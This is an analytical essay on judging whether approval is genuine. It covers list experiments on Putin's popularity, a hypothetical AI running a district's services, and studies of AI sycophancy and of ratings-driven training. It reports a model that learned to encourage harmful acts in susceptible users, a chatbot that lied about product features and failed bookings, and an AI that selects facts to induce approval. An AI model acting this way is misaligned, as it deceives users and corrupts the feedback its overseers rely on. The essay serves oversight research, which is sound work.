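In January 2015, 86% of Russians told interviewers from the Levada Center, a respected polling organisation, that they supported Vladimir Putin's activities. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues tested whether they meant it in *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017). Respondents who saw a list of three other current politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and those who saw the same list with Putin added supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported him. With about 1,600 respondents, the margin of error was roughly ten points, so the result was compatible with the 86%.

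The researchers then checked the method with a placebo list, where people have no reason to lie about the added item. The item was support for Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader. When asked directly, 60% of respondents said they supported him, but the estimate from the list was 51%. Fear can hardly explain that gap. People seem to count fewer items when the list is longer, which the researchers call artificial deflation.

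In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, the same team reported a second placebo, which asked people how many personal characteristics on a list applied to them, with "over 55" as the added item. It showed no deflation, so the problem may be specific to lists of political figures. The team also considered whether the method could overstate Putin's support. In January, 33% of those who saw Putin alongside Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin said they supported exactly one of the four. If all of them actually supported nobody but were afraid to say so, Putin's support would have been 47%. The team thought this implausible, since it would mean that nobody supported Putin alone.

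The team repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, after the Russian state had become more repressive. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gaps, but for Castro as well as Putin.

| | Direct question | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% | 23 |
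| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

The later lists put Putin's popularity 10 to 20 points below the polls, but Frye and colleagues think it more likely that the lists undercount and that he was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. If the gap came from people hiding their disapproval, Russians must also have been hiding their dislike of Castro and of Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982 and whose list estimate was 22 points below the direct one. They must also have felt free to discuss the opposition leader Alexei Navalny just after his arrest, because his list estimates were close to the direct ones.

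Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives a rough estimate of how much disapproval people were hiding. For June 2022 this is seven points, give or take about 12. When the researchers used lists of statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", instead of politicians, the gaps were 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so the subtraction found no hidden disapproval. But the subtraction assumes that deflation is the same for both men, and nobody knows what causes deflation. One theory is that careless answers pull every estimate towards 50%. That would lower Putin's figure and could raise Navalny's, but it doesn't fit the results for the Communist candidate Pavel Grudinin, who had 30% support when people answered directly and 18% on the list.

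Frye and colleagues admit that without placebos they might have made strong and possibly very wrong claims about hidden opposition. An overseer could easily make the same mistake about an AI by treating a flaw in a survey method as proof that people lied about approving.

### Popularity that depends on seeming popular

Even sincere support can depend on what people think everyone else believes. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Popularity*, tested this in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021, when Putin's ratings were above 60% but well below their earlier peak. Some respondents read that a strong and stable majority of Russians, about two thirds, supported him. Others read the same figure but were told it was lower than in recent years. A third group read neither.

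People who read that his rating had fallen were 6 to 11 points less likely to support him than the third group. Reading about a strong majority made no significant difference. So the evidence that perceived popularity sustains a leader's support comes from the people who read that his rating had fallen. Buckley and colleagues suggest that most people learned nothing new from the positive version. That may be only part of the reason, since only about 42% of Russians in a December 2021 survey thought that most citizens supported him.

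In one of the surveys, the researchers followed these texts with a list experiment. Support fell there too, which suggests that people had changed their minds and not just become more willing to admit their disapproval. Deflation matters much less here because it should lower the list estimates in all three groups by about the same amount, so it cancels out when we compare them.

If the district's council publishes the 92% figure, some residents may think better of the AI because their neighbours seem to like it. But some of the 92% may have said they approve because they were afraid, and their false answers would then produce sincere approval in others. This approval could disappear quickly if a lower figure came out. Such a change could be reasonable, because learning that many neighbours are unhappy with their care visits is a reason to wonder about the service. The council should check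 whether fear has inflated the figure before publishing it.

### A list experiment in the district

Suppose an outside pollster randomly splits the district's 1,000 adults into two groups of 500. Each person in the first group reports how many of three services they are happy with: the buses, the library and the rubbish collection. The second group's list adds a fourth item, the AI's management of care, repairs, shifts and benefits. The groups average 2.10 and 2.80, and the difference of 0.70 gives a raw estimate that 70% approve of the AI.

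The pollster also runs a placebo list that adds the local museum, which nobody is afraid to criticise. The museum's approval is eight points lower on the list than when people answer directly. Adding eight points to the AI's list estimate gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

If each difference has a standard error of about six points, the corrected estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{6^2+6^2}$, or about 8.5 points, and a 95% margin of about 17. True approval could be anywhere from 61% to 95%, so the experiment can't rule out the 92% that residents stated. Without the placebo, the council would have had an estimate of 70% with a margin of 12, which does rule out 92%. It would have concluded, without good grounds, that at least one resident in ten was hiding disapproval.

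If the 78% estimate is right, 220 residents disapprove and 140 of them, or 64%, say they approve. At the bottom of the range, 310 of 390 would be doing so, or 79%, and at 92% or above, nobody would be hiding disapproval on balance. The council wanted this percentage to judge how far to trust a yes, and the experiment has barely narrowed it down.

Surveying more residents would help, but reducing the margin of error to five points would take about eleven times as many, and the district has only 1,000 adults. The pollster could instead give everyone two different lists of ordinary services, adding the AI to the first list for one group and to the second for the other, so that everyone's answers help measure approval of the AI. If the pollster did the same for the museum, the margin would fall to about 12 points or less, which might be enough to tell 78% from 92%.

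### When the AI runs the survey

A list hides a resident's opinion only from someone who doesn't know what she thinks of the other items. Suppose the AI runs the survey and, from her messages and travel records, puts an 80% chance on her liking exactly two of the three ordinary services, 10% on one and 10% on all three. She sees the longer list, which adds the AI itself, and answers that she likes two of the items. If the AI had put the chance that she disapproves of it at 22%, it should raise that estimate to 69%.

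Language models can already make inferences of this kind. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models could reliably identify people's political alignment even from discussions that were not about politics, and did much better when they combined many texts by the same person. Accuracy varies by topic, however. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), models predicted survey answers from background facts such as party identification. They were right more than 60% of the time about attitudes closely tied to party, such as trust in institutions, but only 40% to 60% of the time about others, such as economic outlook. A resident will still hide her opinion if she thinks the AI can guess it, even if it can't.

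People may also give kinder answers out of politeness. In a 1994 experiment, ten people rated a computer tutor on that same computer and another ten rated it on an identical one in the next room. The first group's ratings averaged 5.6 and the second group's 4.5. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7. The participants may have felt no need to be polite to a computer. But Heyselaar also notes that people now tend to assume all devices are connected, so they may have been polite to both. If so, moving the district's survey to a separate tablet would help only if residents believed that the AI couldn't read it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will keep treating chatbots socially because chatbots are newer and give stronger social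 cues than desktop computers.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites years of research suggesting that people are franker about sensitive topics in automated surveys than with a human interviewer, but it also reports that chattier chatbots got slightly more answers meant to make the respondent look good. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents to a small follow-up were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as crime and personal finances with an AI as with a person. But people may be less frank with the district's AI because, unlike an automated survey caller, it can cancel their care visits.

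For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, Claude interviewed about 81,000 of its own users about what they want from AI. Anthropic removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the answers, which protects users from the staff. But the users were still talking to Claude, so some may have been kinder about AI than they would have been with a stranger. Most probably had little to fear from an honest answer, though, because Claude doesn't decide, for example, who gets home help.

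The council can measure how much the interviewer affects people's answers by having the AI survey a random half of residents and an outside pollster survey the rest on paper. If 92% approve when the AI asks and 80% when the pollster does, the gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about four. This is much more precise than a list experiment, but it misses anyone equally afraid of both interviewers, and it can't separate fear from politeness.

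### Secret ballots and outside pollsters

In a secret ballot, every adult marks an identical slip of paper in a booth, and people with no connection to the AI count the slips. Voters don't have to work out an answer from a count of services, so there is no deflation, and no sampling error if everyone votes. The council should require everyone to use the booth, because if it were optional, using it would suggest that a voter had something to hide. It should also publish only the total for the whole district. If it published results by street and all eight residents of one street had voted no, the AI would know how each of them had voted.

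Where a ballot is impractical, the council could use randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each resident tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she writes "disapprove" whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she answers truthfully. About half of the people who approve will therefore write "disapprove". If 61% of all the answers are "disapprove", the council can estimate that about 22% of residents really do disapprove, with a margin of error of about six points if all 1,000 take part. If an AI thought there was a 22% chance that a particular resident disapproved, seeing her write "disapprove" would raise that chance only to 36%. The method fails if frightened residents ignore the coin and write "approve" anyway.

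An outside pollster solves other problems, because an AI that runs its own survey can choose whom to ask, how to word the questions and which answers to report. The pollster should take names from the electoral roll instead of the AI's contact list, write to people by post and keep the individual answers where the AI can't get them. Residents also need to know about these safeguards, much as the prisoners in the 1976 report needed contact with outsiders that they could trust to be private.

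A secret ballot protects individuals from punishment for their votes, but fear of the result can still influence them. The men at Jackson who wanted to keep their drug trials would have had the same reason to vote for them in a secret ballot. If residents think a poor score will bring back the old housing office, many will vote for the AI because they prefer it to the office, even if they would rather have neither. If they think the AI will reduce services across any district that votes against it, hiding their names doesn't help, because the threat applies to all of them. The council should therefore say before the vote what will happen after each result, offer more than one alternative and guarantee everyone basic care whatever the outcome.

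### Why secrecy doesn't reveal induced approval

All of these methods test for a difference between what people say openly and what they would say in private. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and the 1989 model takes that preference as given, without explaining where it came from. The memo for PONARS Eurasia likewise concluded that most of Putin's support was genuine, but that pro-Kremlin media might have shaped it.

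Approval that an AI has induced is sincere, so people's private and public answers will not differ. The man who has stopped wanting a later care visit and the woman who believes the AI's monthly messages will both count the AI among the services they like, vote for it in a secret ballot and recommend it to a pollster.

Suppose a ballot confirms that 780 residents privately approve, but 300 of them would change their minds if they learned how the AI had selected the facts in its messages. Then only 480 residents endorse its control. Of the 520 who don't, 440 (85%) said yes in the original survey, 140 because they were afraid and 300 because the AI had convinced them. A council that considered only fear would count those 300 as endorsers, put the figure at 64% (140 of 220), and treat each yes as better evidence of endorsement than it is. If the secret ballot had instead shown 92% approval,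 the council could rule out fear of individual punishment as a major cause, but it would still have to find out what the AI had been telling the voters.

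## What approval ratings of AI systems record

Most people who rate a chatbot have little reason to fear it, so their ratings are a good place to look for approval that is sincere but mistaken. Researchers can compare a rating with what the AI wrote, what the user did next and sometimes how the user felt about it later. Sharma and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind in their study of Claude conversations, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

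### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

On their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, pulls her value judgements away from her own values, or leads her to act against those values. A transcript rarely reveals what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects:

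- Reality distortion: the AI confirms a doubtful belief, such as that a user's colleagues are spying on him, or makes something up.
- Value judgement distortion: the user asks the AI who is right or wrong, and it delivers a verdict, for example that his girlfriend is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the AI takes personal decisions for the user or writes his personal messages, which he sends unchanged.

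They also recorded four amplifying factors, which do no harm in themselves but might make it more likely. These were vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it and "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as a superior and in extreme cases calls it "Master". (Several of them match the criteria for undue influence in Californian law.)

The 1.5 million conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as routine coding, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. In a test, over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because a grader that always chose "mild" would also meet it except where the human's grade was "severe".

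Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases as follows.

| | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild distortion potential was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Potential also tended to rise with the severity of each amplifying factor.

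The researchers then looked for signs of actual distortion. They found users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 270. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message has no particular reason to go back and tell Claude.

### Regret as a test

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

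The low ratings are partly a product of the method. The researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and someone who has just typed that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. So the result doesn't show that people generally lower their opinion of an AI after acting on its advice. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. The researchers often identified those cases by something the user had done because of the belief, such as ending a relationship, and most of these users went on believing it.

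Suppose a man asks Claude to write a message to his sister and sends it unchanged. She is hurt, and he realises he would never have put it that way. He can tell from her reaction and his own sense of how he talks to her, neither of which came from the AI. A second man asks whether his neighbours are watching him, and the AI wrongly says they are. He confronts them, they start avoiding him, and he takes this as further proof. He feels no regret, because the false belief also shapes how he interprets the consequences.

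A lack of regret is therefore much stronger evidence that a conversation went well for uncharacteristic messages than for false beliefs. Suppose half of all such conversations went wrong, and nobody regrets one that went well. If 60% of people who sent an uncharacteristic message later say they regret it, hearing no regret lowers the probability that a conversation went wrong from 50% to 29%. If only 5% of people with a new false belief recognise it, hearing no regret lowers the probability only to 49%.

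Regret can also mislead an overseer in the other direction, by suggesting that the AI distorted what a person meant when it did not. A woman may regret sending a message because it ended a friendship, even though it expressed exactly what she thought.

The ratings have other limits. Users who rate a conversation are more likely to be delighted or annoyed than those who don't. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody can tell which reply prompted it. The researchers could not follow users over time or find out how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. They did find the same pattern within each subject area, so it isn't only because people rate relationship advice more generously than code. But users might still give a long, personal conversation a thumbs-up for its warmth, regardless of how it affected their judgement.

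Some of the approval may also be well founded. Anthropic emphasises that these users asked "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer, so they were not passive victims. A woman who goes blank under stress may want exact words for a difficult phone call and still be glad of them years later. Her conversation could nonetheless count as having action distortion potential, but an overseer would be wrong to discard her thumbs-up for that reason.

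Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers don't know why. One possibility is that models made fewer simple mistakes for users to report, so personal conversations made up more of the feedback. If so, a developer who trained on the ratings would rely more on personal conversations, where ratings are least reliable, even if no user changed how they rate.

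### Choosing the best of 32 replies

High ratings do more harm if they influence training, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model favoured disempowering replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each 32 times. The preference model scored the answers, and the researchers looked at which answer scored highest in increasingly large sets.

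If 40% of the replies to every prompt are disempowering, a preference model whose scores don't depend on disempowerment will rank a disempowering reply first 40% of the time, however many replies it compares. A model that always scores disempowering replies below the others will rank one first only when every reply is disempowering, which happens 16% of the time with two replies and 1% of the time with five. A model that favours disempowering replies will rank one first more often as the number of replies grows.

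The preference model in the test, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, behaved much like the indifferent one. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones. This is better than users' ratings alone would suggest, presumably because the model was also trained on other material. But an indifferent preference model does not correct bad tendencies the AI already has.

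The prompts were artificial, and picking the best of 32 replies is weaker optimisation than a full training run. The grading was also unreliable. Claude sometimes put two replies with identical advice in different classes because one included a phrase like "but you know best".

### Flattery in controlled experiments

Experiments can supply the comparison that the Claude ratings lack, by giving similar people different replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how often AI models side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where readers had judged that the writer did. On average, the 11 AI models they tested said in 51% of these cases that the writer was not at fault.

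The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The imagined disputes produced similar differences in how people rated the AI and larger differences in how they judged the dispute.

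The comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery, because the researchers had told the critical model to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap must come from people's dislike of being condemned. But participants apparently could not tell that the sycophantic model had been instructed to take their side, since they described it as objective or fair about as often as people described the critical one that way. Cheng and colleagues told everyone at the end which model they had talked to. Anyone who repeats the experiment could ask for a second rating at that point, which would come close to testing endorsement directly.

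In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona was instructed to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, the soft and hard sycophants were instructed to agree with users to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. The researchers then asked questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

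Two hundred people each discussed three political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas and rated it on five-point scales.

| Persona | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophant | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
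| Hard sycophant | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users clearly liked the objective persona least, but they rated the other three about equally. The baseline held on to the right answer nearly seven times as often as the hard sycophant, but an overseer who had only the ratings could not have told them apart. One reason may be that the baseline already flattered users a good deal. In one set of questions with two possible answers, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time.

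These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The researchers measured accuracy in one task and approval in another, a discussion of a four-day week in which nobody saw the persona give up a correct answer. The objective persona may also have been blunter, in which case its low rating for respect was accurate. In a second experiment, 198 people used the personas to improve two emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever persona they used. So flattery doesn't always leave the user worse off, at least on an easy task.

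People can also like an adviser without being swayed by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated an AI's advice as more sycophantic than a human adviser's (5.68 against 4.81) but still preferred it. Neither kind of advice changed what they did when their choices carried a reward.

Some users test AI systems for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user deliberately proposed weak business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object. Others compared its answers with those of rival models. Some people who were isolated or recovering from trauma knew that ChatGPT was affirming them and wanted it to. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related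 to flattery, so they can't say how common any of this is. But someone who has caught an AI flattering her and still values its support already knows much of how her approval arose, so it is better evidence than most people's approval.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of ratings changing a model that the public was using. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th the company had seen that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

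Each of OpenAI's reward signals has its own weight in training. The company thinks the update's changes, including the new thumbs signal, together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if nobody sets out to reward flattery.

| | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
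| Flattering reply | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Neither reply's scores change, but the flattering one ranks higher overall once the thumbs ratings carry enough weight. A small preference can have a large effect because training keeps pushing towards whatever scores higher, even if the difference is small.

OpenAI partly defended the ratings on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That fits the earlier calculation for the district, in which the council learned more from a refusal than from an approval. A developer could use thumbs-down ratings to find faults and give thumbs-up ratings much less weight, although users may also click thumbs-down on a true answer they dislike.

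Users' taste for flattery misled OpenAI first in training and again in the A/B tests before launch. Both drew on user approval, so the good A/B results were not the independent confirmation they appeared to be. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. The company has since promised to add such tests and to block a launch over problems like this even when the A/B results are good.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

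In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users approved of sensible advice, but 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The model learned to encourage that 2% and kept giving sensible advice to everyone else.

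Training on ratings rewards a chatbot for treating users differently in this way. If all users approve only of the reply they are looking for, a chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice satisfies 98% of them, one that encourages everyone satisfies 2%, and one that can tell the two groups apart can satisfy them all. In the main version of the experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on those particular cues.

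This behaviour is easy to miss. An overseer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model also scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data, but this made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the test scores. Using another AI to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a flight-booking setting, a model that had been lying about failed bookings learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

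These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward bad advice. Later evidence from real users supports part of the prediction. The April 2025 update confirmed that ratings can push a public model towards flattery, but that model flattered users in general. Sharma and colleagues found that a small minority of users had highly rated, potentially harmful conversations, and that such conversations were more common when users were vulnerable. They could not tell whether training had caused this, because many of these users had asked for the replies they got and the researchers' preference model did not strongly favour such replies. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

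A public model could still treat dependent people differently without anyone noticing. An overseer can test for this by sending a model the same question from two invented users, one self-reliant and the other unable to manage without the AI, and comparing the answers over many pairs. Some differences would be appropriate, because a good adviser speaks differently to someone in distress. The overseer would look for replies that a user would like more but benefit from less.

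In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery worked about equally well on people with different personalities and attitudes to AI, so an overseer should not assume that only vulnerable people are affected. Discarding vulnerable users' ratings would leave much of the problem in place and ignore the views of the people who may need the service most.

### Later ratings and better-informed ratings

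In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Two experiments suggest that what people find out before giving a rating matters more than the delay itself. Waiting does seem sensible, though, because people often see the results of advice only after they have rated it.

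*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. In three groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. A fourth group had no AI. Many suggested topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do some harm. People rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, its users were almost as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people.

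These effects are small, but comparing the flattering AI with a neutral version is fairer than comparing it with a hostile critic. Participants rated each conversation as soon as it ended, so the study doesn't show whether they would still have agreed with their first-week ratings in the third week. It does show that using a flattering AI for three weeks did not turn people against it.

In another of the experiments, 500 people compared all three versions in brief conversations without knowing which was which, and 54.6% still chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many chose it because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, which are reasonable grounds for choosing someone to talk to but poor grounds for choosing an adviser.

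In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied what customers knew when they rated a shopping chatbot, while hardly making them wait longer. They trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of a conversation, as in standard training, and another on hindsight feedback, which is ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television he bought had the resolution he wanted. AI models played the customers during training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

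| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the purchase, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

One of the two chatbots had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. At first people liked both chatbots equally. Once they had learned whether the product met their needs, that chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the other's stayed the same.

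The theory behind hindsight feedback explains the difference. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, including what the product is like, and $U(s,z)$ how well things turn out for her, given what she decides to buy. An immediate rating reflects the first of these quantities and a hindsight rating the second:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

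In the first, $b(z)$ is what she believes about the world, so the chatbot can raise her rating by giving her false beliefs. In the second, $P$ is an estimate of the world that the conversation cannot change, so the chatbot can raise the rating only by helping her decide better. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the outcomes come from the AI's own imperfect simulation, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her.

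A customer who buys a television finds out at once whether it has the right resolution. Advice about leaving a husband may have no clear outcome for years, and a simulation would have to guess what the woman's life would have been like if she had stayed. Using hindsight feedback also means assuming that the conversation changed the customer's beliefs but not what she wants. If the district's AI persuades a man that six o'clock is the ideal time for a care visit, he will be just as pleased after the visit as before it. His hindsight rating would resemble the "final reward" that Carroll and colleagues criticised, because it would be based on his altered view.

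In the shopping experiment, the researchers supplied the truth. The man who thinks his neighbours are watching him gets no such correction, so he would probably give another thumbs-up if asked again in six months. Delayed ratings would be useful only if the developer gave people something to check their opinion against, such as the result of a complaint or an account from somebody the AI did not choose.

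Delayed surveys also miss people who have stopped using the service, and those with regrets are probably more likely to stop. The company should therefore choose the sample on the day of the conversation and keep contacting the people in it after they leave.

Sharma and colleagues suggest training preference models to take people's empowerment into account. This would not depend on users noticing the problem, but someone would have to define a good reply. If the definition resembled the researchers' own noisy grader, an AI could score well by adding "but you know best" to the same advice. It might also start refusing to give direct answers to people who want them, such as the woman with the difficult phone call. A developer could check for this by asking her later whether the reply had helped.

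### Raters who have nothing to lose

The evidence that flattery raises ratings is strong, because it comes from randomised experiments as well as from real use. The evidence about dependence is weaker, because people who say they would use a model again, or who come to like it over three weeks, may still be able to stop easily. These studies show almost nothing about coercion, because hardly anyone in them had anything to lose by giving a low rating. The experiments paid people regardless of what they thought of the AI, and Claude could not cut off a user's services for a thumbs-down. Some attached users may have worried that complaints would lead the company to change or withdraw their favourite model, as other companies have done, but nobody measured this.

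The methods would probably miss coercion. The resident who approves of the district's AI because she is afraid of losing her mother's care has accurate beliefs about it and knows what she values. Her messages are short and polite. A classifier that looked for delusions, dependence on moral verdicts or scripted love letters would flag none of them. Hindsight feedback would not help either, since she would be just as afraid after the next care visit.

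Researchers could study fear on a small scale by recruiting 600 volunteers for online tasks, with an AI that gives each person fairly poor instructions and decides who gets the better-paid tasks in the next round. They would tell half the volunteers that the AI sees their ratings and the other half that only the researchers do, and pay everyone the full amount at the end. If 30% gave the AI a thumbs-down when it couldn't see the rating and 12% did when it could, then about 18 of every 30 dissatisfied people would have hidden their opinion, with a margin of error of roughly six. That would give overseers an estimate of how many people say yes without meaning it, although it would probably be too low for the district, where residents could lose care visits rather than a few dollars.

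## Deciding how much weight approval deserves

No single test for fear, dependence or the AI's own influence catches every kind of misleading approval, so the council needs several before deciding how much weight to give the 92%. There seems to be no established standard for combining them, so the procedure below, which is untested as a whole, draws on methods from survey research, law and medical ethics.

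### Five tests in the district

The 92% has weight to the extent that it supports the claim that most residents endorse the AI's control.

| Test | The 92% gains weight if | It loses weight if |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | About as many people approve in the booth | Far fewer do |
| Independent advice | Most approvers still approve after a private talk about what they are giving up | Many change their minds |
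| Check on who shaped the beliefs | Approval rises and falls with the quality of the service | Approval depends mostly on whether people read the AI's messages |
| Trial period away | Most people go back when returning and staying away are equally easy | Most stay away |
| Second question after living without the AI | Most still want the AI to have the final say | Most want someone else to have it |

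The ballot should come first because it takes little effort and a bad result can end the inquiry. If only 40% of residents approve in the booth, the AI lacks majority support, and the council can disregard the 92% figure without finding out why the 40% approve. High approval in the booth is much less conclusive, since people whom the AI has misled will sincerely vote for it.

The second question would be the most informative, provided that people answer it in secret and have heard an independent account of the AI's messages. By then they will have depended on somebody else for a while and can compare that with depending on the AI. The council could invite 200 randomly chosen residents to have a council officer arrange their services for three months. It would guarantee their care visits and let them return to the AI afterwards. The AI would stop sending them messages, and an adviser with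 no stake in the outcome would explain how it had selected the facts in its earlier ones. At the end, each resident would write on an anonymous slip who should have the final say over their services, and then decide whether to go back to the AI.

Suppose 160 people accept the invitation and 112 of them, or 70%, name the AI. The 40 who declined may differ from the rest, perhaps because they were more anxious about their care. Support among all 200 would be 56% if none of the 40 would have named the AI and 76% if all of them would have, with a sampling margin of six or seven points on each figure. The 92% would deserve more weight, because most residents probably endorse the AI's control, but the council should quote the new range from then on. If only 48 of the 160 named the AI, support would be between 24% and 44%, and the 92% would deserve almost no weight.

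The trial compares the AI with one particular officer. An officer with extra staff could outperform any ordinary service for three months, while almost any system would look good next to the old housing office. The council should publish the waiting times under both arrangements so people can judge whether the comparison was fair.

Long reliance can also distort the comparison. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a measure of how much ground a person has lost by taking an AI's advice:

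$$Dis_t = V^{alone}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V^{beh}_t]$$

The first term is how well she could have done with no AI, starting from her original situation $x_0$ and judged by her original values $u_0$. The second is how well she can expect to do from time $t$ onwards, given how she now behaves, judged by the same values. Suppose she could once have arranged her own care to a standard of 60 out of 100, and with the AI she now gets 50, a loss of 10 points. If she has forgotten how to arrange care and would now manage only 35 alone, she will be glad to return to 50 after a trial period without the AI. Her approval will be sincere, but the trial won't reveal the loss. To detect it, the council could compare her with newcomers who have never used the AI, and tell her the result before asking her the second question.

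### The cost of each mistake

The council can treat coerced assent as endorsement, or it can override people who mean what they say. Which mistake is worse depends on the power in question. Let $p$ be the probability that residents endorse one of the AI's powers, $A$ the harm of leaving that power in place if they don't, and $B$ the harm of removing it if they do. Keeping the power does less expected harm if

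$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

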